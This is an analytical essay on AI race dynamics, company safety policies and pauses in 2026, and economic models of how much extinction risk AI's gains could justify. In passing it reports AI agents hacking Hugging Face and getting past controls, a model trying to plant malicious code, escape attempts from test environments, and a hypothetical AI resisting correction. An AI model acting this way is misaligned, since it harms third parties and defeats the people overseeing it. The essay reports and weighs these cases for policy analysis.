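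The size of the winner's advantage also matters in most of these models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the winner of an AI race between countries could dominate the losers. If it couldn't, each side would have less reason to take risks to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual halt easier to sustain. But it also describes a case in which the leading country would rather stop, while the one behind continues because it sees a chance to overtake.

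Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models companies that can learn from a rival's release whether their own similar product is safe. When the technology is probably safe, competition for customers may lead them to release it too early. As the danger rises, each would rather let the other go first. If the danger is high enough, both delay release to test their products further, then use the results to decide whether to release them. The model assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, which is more realistic for a faulty chatbot than for an agent that has escaped onto the internet.

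The leaders of two frontier companies have said they would prefer mutual restraint. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Companies prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so their answers don't settle which kind of race they are in. A company that was sure its rivals were going slowly would speed up in a prisoner's dilemma but stay slow in a stag hunt. What companies have done when restraint cost them money is better evidence than what they say they would do.

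### If automation is coming anyway

Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation will come eventually, but they accept that people may be able to delay it. Delay is all that a pause or pacing is meant to achieve. In a 2025 podcast that Mowshowitz reviewed, Besiroglu and Erdil didn't expect AI that could do every remote worker's job until 2040 to 2045. If a limit on development moved that date from 2040 to 2045, automation would be just as inevitable, but people would have five more years to prepare.

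Mechanize's own essay implies that the speed of automation isn't fixed. Mechanize ends it by asking software engineers whether they want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Those engineers can accelerate automation only if others wouldn't do the same work just as quickly, and in that case declining the work can slow automation down.

Even if automation is inevitable, that doesn't make it good. Everyone dies eventually, but people still pay doctors to postpone death. Barnett and colleagues argue separately that automation is desirable, because they expect it to bring great abundance and medical cures that extend billions of lives. That argument depends on how large the gains and harms are, not on whether automation is avoidable.

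In the original two-company example, slowing down alone would do a lot of good, contrary to what a company might argue. If one of two fast companies slows down, the chance of catastrophe falls from 10% to 5%, and outsiders gain an average of $100 billion. The company that slows down loses $35 billion, so it has a selfish reason to keep going.

In the stag hunt, the first fast company creates all the risk, so slowing down alone achieves nothing. The stag hunt fits better if the main danger is that whoever first builds a superintelligence will lose control of it. Accidents like the attack on Hugging Face are closer to the original example, because each company's tests add to the danger.

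## What have AI companies done when restraint was costly?

If incentives outweigh promises, we would expect AI companies to weaken a safety promise once keeping it might put them behind their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their written promises in this way. But both also paused some training in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic postponed its next generation of models although no law or accident forced it to.

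### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for dealing with dangerous models. It lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards are in place. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its rivals did.

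Anthropic dropped some smaller promises first. It had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it gave this up, explaining that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. On 14 May 2025 it also narrowed the security standard for its next level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level came from users who bypassed a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

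Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in the same month. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for releasing a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised earlier. Both changes to its commitments may have been sensible, but they also made the release easier.

OpenAI made its promises depend on other companies in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

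- Lowering the safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause makes some sense for deliberate misuse. If a rival's model provides anyone with instructions for making a nerve agent, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can get them from the rival.

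The clause makes much less sense for accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage would have been no smaller if a rival had also been careless. The first condition should therefore stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards against accidents, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether that condition is met.

The third condition would also let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all do the same, and the most careless company would in effect set the standard for the industry.

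### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this the policy's most significant update yet and describe the old version as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability.

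Anthropic gives its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the most careless developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it had put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

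The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is large for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI have security strong enough to stop even well-funded government hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic itself promises only to complete research projects on how to reach that level of security, keep detailed records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish risk reports for outsiders to review.

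Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in some situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
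| It has strong evidence that a rival has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A rival with weak safeguards is close behind or ahead | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row describes the normal situation in a race, in which Anthropic remains free to continue. It promises to delay only when it is unlikely to lose the lead by doing so, or when its rivals are being careful too. The promise in the second row could help companies in a stag hunt, where each holds back as long as the others do. But that promise requires strong evidence about every relevant rival, and developers usually keep their newest models secret.

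These promises apply once Anthropic's models can replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or once AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, when it specified that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing down.

Anthropic didn't use its change to the threshold to avoid meeting it, although changing a threshold shortly before reaching it invites suspicion. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company announced in the autumn that it had met the threshold. An outside estimate described in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) is consistent with that announcement. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was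 improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They attributed much of the increase to AI itself.

Even so, the policy probably didn't require Anthropic to slow down. OpenAI's best model was about as capable as Anthropic's, so Anthropic had no clear lead. The July attack on Hugging Face also makes it doubtful that there was strong evidence OpenAI had contained the risk.

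Anthropic met at least one of its published safety goals early. In February 2026 it set out to build an automated system that would find ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside testers it pays. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October, almost three months before the target date, though Anthropic judged the result itself. Better filters also help Anthropic release models, so it had little reason to break this promise.

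### Pauses after the summer's accidents

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including the British test in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code.

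Both companies used the time to improve their controls. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and stops the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters.

The pauses must have cost the companies money, since expensive computers did less of the work they were bought for. But carrying on would also have been risky, because a second attack within weeks could have led to lawsuits or new laws while both companies were preparing to sell shares. And because the two pauses came at about the same time, neither company can have fallen far behind the other.

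Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". If a company decides for itself when to pause and for how long, its rivals can't plan around the pause or count on the next one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the title doesn't refer only to AI that far outperforms people.

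Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
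3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the Accord sets no deadlines or penalties and creates no legal duties, so a company can take as long as it likes to appoint an auditor or act on the auditor's findings. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

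Signing the Accord required little change from the companies. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that they had already put several of the practices in place. OpenAI had some of these controls in July, and its agents got past them. The Accord also does not limit how fast companies train new models, so a company could set up all four layers and still go as fast as its computers allow. The Accord may be most useful as a list that outsiders can check the companies against. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu.

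### OpenAI's delayed share offering

On the day of the signing, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may have been a real sacrifice. Public shareholders can punish a company for a weak quarter, so a chief executive who expects to slow down has good reason to stay private until he has done so.

But OpenAI kept raising money and releasing products. Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and that on the same day it launched products designed to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's presentation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems.

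The delay also had an ordinary business explanation. A company that has just admitted to attacking strangers' computers may get a better price for its shares if it waits. OpenAI's delay is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and so is Altman's agreement in September that the industry needed to pace frontier development. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had held back a finished model while a rival released a similar one.

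### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic has given up more than the others. It has begun working with the embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September. On 30 November Amodei announced further steps, which Constantin summarises:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models. It will start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't good enough by then.
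- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Some launches have already slipped.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable.

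Anthropic wants the extra six weeks to improve the next model's alignment and make the model harder to steal. Its old policy would have required a delay for reasons like these, but Anthropic had withdrawn that promise nine months earlier. This delay is the best evidence that companies sometimes slow down without being forced to.

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the risk to Anthropic, but the delay slows progress only slightly. Suppose Anthropic's models keep improving twice as fast as a year earlier, as METR estimated, and the delay stops all improvement for six weeks. In the remaining 46 weeks, they would improve as much as they used to in 92, so progress over the year would still be about 77% faster than before.

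Investors didn't seem to worry that Anthropic would fall behind its rivals. ABC News reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which may have excited some investors. Others may have hoped that a law like the one Amodei proposed would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

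Anthropic also had something to gain from the announcement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and on 19 November, its first day on the stock market, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A visible delay might help it keep employees who shared their worries. The delay was still real, but this suggests that public pressure can offset some of what a company loses through restraint.

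None of the new measures is in Anthropic's formal policy yet. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version as current. Amodei hopes to formalise the measures over time, but until then the company could abandon the 14-day wait without amending its policy.

### Is a 14-day wait worth anything?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation of Claude is almost worthless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, in which case the waits would add 84 days.

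Even 84 days is probably too generous. Anthropic promises only to keep the new model out of this research, so its staff can carry on with the previous one. If the new model would have made research 20% faster, the old one does in 14 days what the new one would have done in 11.7, and the wait costs 2.3 days of progress. In general,

delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up).

The table applies this to Anthropic's wait and to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as an initial legal requirement for all developers.

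| Length of the wait | Delay if the new model makes research 20% faster | Delay if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

Over six generations, a 14-day wait would therefore delay progress by two to six weeks.

The wait can still be useful if Anthropic spends it looking for faults before the model helps to build its successor. The summer's incidents suggest how long that takes. OpenAI took up to 13 days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and up to 54 days to record the Medicare breach. A two-week wait would have covered only the first case, and a 60-day wait would have covered both, though OpenAI may find such problems faster now that it has better monitoring.

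Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and an experiment, and the company may lengthen the wait. Häggström objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer period on its own. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic's reply, given in its 2026 policy, is that careless rivals would then set the pace. A longer wait is a good test of that reply because it would slow Anthropic far less than stopping would. By the figures above, going from 14 to 60 days would set Anthropic back about one to three weeks per generation.

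### The race to the top

Amodei's main defence of staying at the frontier is that Anthropic can make other companies safer by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

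Some of the record fits Amodei's account. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators soon after Amodei did, and by the end of September six companies had signed an accord that included outside evaluation. But OpenAI may have had other reasons for each of these steps, especially after the July attack. Amodei also doesn't name the practices or companies in his hiring story.

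A company also finds it easier to relax a promise if its main rival has already done so. OpenAI adopted its clause about careless rivals in April 2025, and Anthropic made its own promises depend on competitors ten months later, though Anthropic may not have been copying OpenAI.

Competition for staff should push companies most strongly toward practices that job candidates can see and that cost less than losing those candidates. A safety report is visible and cheap to publish. Postponing a model for a year could cost billions of dollars, and a researcher who wants to work with the most powerful models may prefer a company that hasn't postponed its own. Amodei's mechanism can therefore influence companies but do little to slow the race.

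Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to improve their safety practices, but also to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety improvements don't make up for the faster race. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes.

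Mowshowitz also has a smaller doubt about the hiring story. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practice they think the company wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to do what it thought right. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes accepts near-term losses to do so, but says that at other times it doesn't. The race to the top depends on how rivals respond when Anthropic makes its largest sacrifices. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind postponed a model for safety reasons in the months after Anthropic did, that would support Amodei far more than another published framework would.

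### Has the frontier slowed since September?

Nothing in the public record suggests that Google DeepMind has slowed down. It released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Hassabis had backed the direction of Amodei's plan, but on 29 November his company credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap in ability, Constantin reports.

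The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, is a better measure of progress than the number of releases, because a company can divide the same progress into more models or add cheap versions of old ones. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI judged that the new record beat the earlier trend. Eight days later, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

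Two months after its chief executive called for slower progress, and three weeks before he announced the delay, Anthropic released the most capable model measured up to then. A customer could reasonably see no restraint in this, though companies probably began work on the autumn's models before September, so these scores mostly reflect earlier decisions. Still, no leading company held back enough finished work to stop the record from rising.

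Anthropic's delay will appear in the index later, if at all. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points. If only Anthropic waits, the delay may lower the record by even less, because OpenAI or Google DeepMind can set the next one. A researcher who looked only at the index could easily miss a real sacrifice by one company.

January will be a harder test for Anthropic. If a rival has pulled clearly ahead by then and Anthropic still extends the delay because its safety work is unfinished, it will have shown restraint at a serious commercial cost. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will need its evaluators' findings to tell whether it had finished the safety work or had only waited as long as it could afford to.

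## How much catastrophic risk would the gains justify?

A six-week delay is short for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists that estimate along with similar ones from Altman and Musk, who also continue to build frontier AI. Whether such a gamble could be worth taking depends on how much people would gain, how much they value staying alive, and how much more income would matter to them once they were rich.

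### What a year of life is worth

Economists estimate the value of life from what people will pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 1,000 workers would each give up $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of a fatal accident, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US government agencies use roughly that figure when they set safety rules.

If the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each of those years is worth $250,000. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares this with average consumption of about $40,000 a year, which makes a year of life worth about six years' consumption.

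Not everyone values a life at $10 million. Gans reports that the economist Judy Chevalier estimated a value of about $750,000 per life from what society spends on preventing asteroid impacts. That is less than $19,000 per year of life, under half of what the average American consumes in a year. Most people would surely give up more than half of a year's spending to be alive for that year, so Chevalier's figure probably reflects how little governments spend on preventing rare disasters.

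A better objection is that the $10 million figure is based on how people value tiny risks. Someone who accepts $10,000 for a one-in-1,000 chance of death might refuse any sum for a one-in-three chance.

### How long to keep using a dangerous AI

Jones's answer depends heavily on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

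Jones measures how good a year of life is with the formula

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ),

or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ is 1. Here c is consumption, with today's level set at 1, and being dead scores 0. The constant ū is chosen so that a year of life today is worth six years' consumption. It is 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3.

When γ is above 1, the score cannot exceed ū, however rich people become. With γ at 2, a year of life scores 6 today and would score 7 with unlimited wealth, an improvement of only one sixth.

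In Jones's first model, each year of using an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society chooses how long to use it. At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% chance of death is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

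| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start using AI, whatever γ is, because the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption and the gain is 10%. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% reduces the justified period of use from 40 years to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works, and nobody can measure the actual risk.

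### A single gamble

A simpler version, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, shows how the size of the economic gain limits the risk it can justify. Suppose AI either kills everyone at once or permanently multiplies everyone's consumption by m, and that consumption would stay constant without AI. A year of life is again worth six years' consumption.

With γ at 1, a year scores 6 without AI and 6 + ln m if the gamble succeeds. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of success times 6 + ln m is more than 6, so the largest acceptable risk is

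ln m ÷ (6 + ln m).

If AI makes people ten times richer, ln m is about 2.3 and the limit is 2.3 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 28%. For higher values of γ, (1 − m^(1−γ)) ÷ (γ − 1) replaces ln m. The first three rows of the table use the 2030 GDP gains from Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

| Effect of AI on consumption | Limit if γ = 1 | Limit if γ = 2 | Limit if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% higher (modest scenario) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
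| 8.3% higher (substantial scenario) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 32.4% higher (extreme scenario) | 4.5% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Doubled | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Ten times higher | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | any risk short of certainty | 14.3% | 7.7% |

For small gains, the highest catastrophic risk they would justify is roughly a sixth of the percentage gain, and γ hardly affects it. The value of γ becomes important only if AI makes people several times richer.

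A 10% risk of extinction would therefore be far too high even in the extreme scenario. To justify that risk, AI would have to roughly double consumption if γ is 1 and triple it if γ is 2. If γ is 3, no amount of wealth would be enough. Someone who expects Acemoglu's gain of about 1% shouldn't accept a risk above 0.2%.

These limits are slightly too high for the three scenarios, because replacing worn-out computers and buildings would use up part of the extra GDP. But the scenarios stop at 2030, and the gains could keep growing after that. Someone who expects explosive growth can defend a much larger risk than someone who expects AI to resemble the internet. However, as Jones points out, AI powerful enough to bring enormous gains is also the most likely to be dangerous, so an optimist about growth can't simply adopt a sceptic's low estimate of the risk.

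### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model has a one-time risk, as in the illustration, but consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. Because people would get richer anyway, they gain less from AI, and less risk is worth taking. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, the largest risk worth taking is 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3.

The limits are far higher if AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model.

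| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2 or 3, halving the death rate is worth more than making people infinitely rich. This is because an extra healthy year is worth about as much as the year before it, while a tenth car adds little to anyone's life. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both change life expectancy.

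Even with no rise in income, a lower death rate could justify accepting a large catastrophic risk. Suppose a woman has a 1% chance of dying each year and also cares 1% less about each year than about the one before. Her expected future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years like the present one. If AI cuts her yearly chance of dying to 0.5%, her future is worth 1 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 67 such years. She would then accept a catastrophic risk of up to 1 − 50 ÷ 67 ≈ 25% in exchange for the lower death rate.

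This is the best case for accepting a substantial risk, and it fits Amodei's hopes for curing most major diseases. But it depends on medicine that doesn't exist yet. Jones also assumes that the death rate never falls without the risky AI. If ordinary research or specialised systems such as AlphaFold would eventually bring the same cures, taking the risk only brings them sooner, and the acceptable risk is lower.

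### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner ask the same question about transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, a benevolent planner chooses for humanity. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. After a takeover, AI makes the important decisions, and consumption grows much faster if the AI's aims match people's.

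In the main case, growth rises to 30% a year, γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. This limit falls to about 0.001% if γ is 2 and rises to 45% if γ is 1.

The analysis also covers disasters that come later. An AI might start with good aims that turn out to be wrong as the world changes, and then resist correction. If that would cause extinction after 50 years, the planner in the main case accepts about a 1.2% chance of it, on top of a tiny immediate risk. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. If the danger kept rising as people consumed more, the planner would never build the AI.

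The 0.28% figure is much lower than Jones's limits, mainly because Growiec and Prettner put a far higher value on life. They score a year of life as zero when consumption is at the minimum needed to survive. Their published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum at roughly a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas Jones uses six.

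Using Jones's value of six in their main case, with nothing else changed, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. With γ at 2, the limit is about 8%. So risk aversion above 1 is not enough to show that AI must be almost perfectly safe, but it still rules out accepting the probabilities of catastrophe that many worried researchers give.

Another of their results is less sensitive to the assumed value of life. With γ at 1, people in a world growing by 30% a year would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80%. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because at that growth rate they would be back to today's standard of living within about seven years.

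### How much to spend on lowering the risk

These comparisons treat the risk that comes with the gains as fixed. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead assumes that AI is coming anyway and that money can make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He also notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

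In Jones's main example, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or the spending did too little.

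The 15.8% fails an ordinary cost-benefit test on his own assumptions. Over ten years, it costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error seems to come from mismatched units, because the formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but the spending in ten-year periods. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably too high as well.

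A smaller programme could still be worthwhile. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years, this would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.09 percentage points. On Jones's assumptions, the spending would lower the risk by only 0.03 points. The programme would pay for itself if the initial risk were 3% instead of 1%, or if the spending were three times as effective as he assumes.

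It could easily be that effective. He assumes that removing a quarter of the total risk would cost a year's US output, about $30 trillion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. Spending has risen since, but researchers probably still have cheap, useful things to try. So there is a good case for spending much more than now, but only a weak one for spending a tenth of GDP.

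### Risks that effort could remove

If money or time can lower the risk, the limits in the earlier table are too lenient, because they only compare building AI with not building it. Building it more safely may be better than either.

Suppose AI would make people ten times richer but carry a 10% risk of extinction. With γ at 2, that risk is within the 13% limit. Now suppose safety work would lower the risk to 2% but use up some of the gains. People should prefer the safer AI as long as it made them at least 1.5 times richer than today. They would give up most of a tenfold gain to avoid eight percentage points of risk because each extra dollar improves their lives less as they get richer. Even with γ at 1, they should prefer the safer AI if it made them a little over five times richer.

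Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a scenario with a much larger risk, in which building AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of permanently losing control of it. Doing more safety research first cuts this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Gan takes the 75% and several other inputs from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

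If those figures were right, going at full speed would be economically indefensible unless the gains were astronomical and γ was about 1. A precaution can be well worth taking and still leave more risk than people should accept. Here, the remaining 8% risk would still be too high for the extreme scenario's gains to justify.

### Nobody knows the probability

The formulas give exact limits on acceptable risk, but estimates of the actual risk are guesses. Growiec and Prettner list published guesses from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will kill everyone). Geoffrey Hinton's guess is about 50%.

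Surveys narrow the range only a little. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their average 16.2%. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50%, but they had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most.

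For a single gamble, the average is a better guide than the median if every answer deserves equal weight. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20% faces the same odds as someone who is sure it's 10%. With γ at 2, a 5% risk, the median answer, would be acceptable if AI raised consumption by about half, but a 16.2% risk, the average, would be too high for any rise in income.

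But some of the researchers know more about the question than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which reports a smaller survey, found that the respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

Growiec and Prettner break the guess about the risk of catastrophe into four parts: whether transformative AI arrives, whether it takes over important decisions, whether its aims are wrong from the start, and, if they aren't, whether they later go wrong beyond correction. If each has a 50% chance, the total risk is 19%. If the last two have a 10% chance each and the first two stay at 50%, it's about 5%. Breaking up the guess at least lets two people see where they disagree, and safety research can affect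 the third and fourth parts.

All these numbers also cover AI as a whole. Building the next model a few months sooner adds only a small part of the total gains and risk, so the test should compare the added gains with the added risk.

The alternative to AI also carries risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) objects that many models treat a stagnant world as free of danger, although technology can also protect people from existing risks. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI responsible for roughly 10 percentage points. If AI halved the other 7 points, it would remove 3.5 points of risk while adding 10. If it added only 1 point, it would reduce the total risk.

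### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it's worse for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off. On the total view, every good life that doesn't happen is a loss, and there could be trillions of them.

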